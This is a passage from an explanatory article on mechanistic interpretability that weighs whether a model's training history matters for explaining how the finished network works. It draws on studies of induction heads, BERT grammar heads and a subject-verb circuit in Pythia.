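The paper describes the high-scoring examples as necessary for the heads to develop, but its results suggest something weaker, because the heads eventually became about as strong without them. The heads also continued to develop when the researchers masked 95% of the examples in part of the training. The repetitive text therefore explains the timing better than it explains why the heads formed at all, which seems to depend on repetition throughout the data. Similarly, the crisis-era loans at the invented bank mattered only as a group.

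The method also measures only direct effects. An induction head relies on other heads in earlier layers, so the method may underestimate the influence of text that helped those heads develop.

### The case for explaining the trained model alone

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend the study of finished models in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what computations a network performs. In their view, a trained network already contains the explanation of its behaviour, in the structures that turn its inputs into outputs, and the researcher's job is to extract it. They want explanations that concern the network itself, refer to real parts of it, follow the causes step by step, and could turn out to be false, but they don't list training history as a requirement.

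Ayonrinde and Jaburi require each step of an explanation to match what happens at each layer of the network, so a good match between outputs isn't enough. Suppose one calculator works out 3 × 4 by adding 4 three times and another looks up the answer in a table. Both give 12, but an account based on repeated addition is faithful only to the calculator that adds.

A strong argument supports their view. A network's parameters and input together determine its output, which for a language model is the probability of each possible next token. If two training runs ended with identical parameters, the models would behave identically, however different their histories were. A complete account of how a model works would therefore not need to include its history.

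*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) studies how a one-billion-parameter Pythia model chooses between "is" and "are" after "The key to the cabinet". It traces most of the choice to 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons process whether the subject is singular or plural, the head carries this information forward, and the other eight neurons affect the choice of verb.

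To test this, they gave the model a singular sentence but set these parts to their values for "The keys to the cabinet". They measured the model's preference as the logarithm of the ratio of the singular verb's probability to the plural verb's. It was +3.48 for singular sentences and −3.48 for plural ones. The swap moved it from +3.48 to −2.29, which is 83% of the way to the plural value. The same parts also worked on sentences from Wikipedia. None of this required a checkpoint from earlier in training.

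Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit several limits. What counts as a good explanation depends on what people already know and what they want to do with it. An account of one network may not explain a system that combines several. The whole project also depends on the conjecture, which they do not argue for, that humans can understand most of the concepts that networks use.

### When a model's history changes the account of how it works

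Saphra told Quanta Magazine that most researchers ask how a model works, while she asks why it works that way. The answer to the first question can be independent of the answer to the second. The invented bank's formula subtracts 3 points for a missed payment. The 3 comes from crisis loans, but the formula would work the same way if it were a typing error.

Training history is more useful when a test on the finished model is ambiguous, as with the head whose removal leaves a score 5 too low. Checkpoints could show that the head once did a job that another part later took over. But the BERT experiment doesn't prove that the finished BERT still uses its grammar heads. It shows that the model needed the pattern, or something close to it, to acquire much of its grammar, and the model could have stopped using the pattern afterwards. To find out, researchers would have to test the finished model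 with something gentler than removal. The swap that Yao and colleagues used is gentler because it gives each part a value it would have for an ordinary sentence.

Training history also matters when an explanation includes a purpose. Researchers can confirm that a head links verbs to their subjects by examining the finished model. But the claim that BERT has this head because grammar requires it is about what would have happened if training had gone differently, so testing it requires a different training run. Ayonrinde and Jaburi exclude explanations by purpose from mechanistic interpretability, so they and Saphra need not disagree about this.

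A third case is a model that is still being trained. By step 2,000 of 143,000, the billion-parameter Pythia model matched verbs to subjects with 99.0% accuracy, and its accuracy stayed high through the end of training (94.8%). Early on, two heads in its last layer carried the information for this task, but by step 18,000 a head in an earlier layer had become the most important. Yao and colleagues found similar changes in ten smaller models, none of which had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end. An accurate account of one checkpoint can therefore be wrong about a later one, even if the model's answers have hardly changed.

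This result is also awkward for Saphra, who told Quanta that if a structure is responsible for an ability, we might expect the two to arise together. In the Pythia model, the head that mattered most at the end of training took on that role long after the ability appeared. Anyone who looked only for heads that emerged with the ability would have picked the wrong ones for the finished model.

Most outsiders can't make these comparisons for commercial models. Saphra says that even companies that allow some access to a model's internals rarely share checkpoints, and that access to more than one training run of a large model is rarer still. Cost is another obstacle. Chen, Luo and Pan also scored training examples for two OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, but retraining was too expensive for them to test whether removing those examples would have made a difference.
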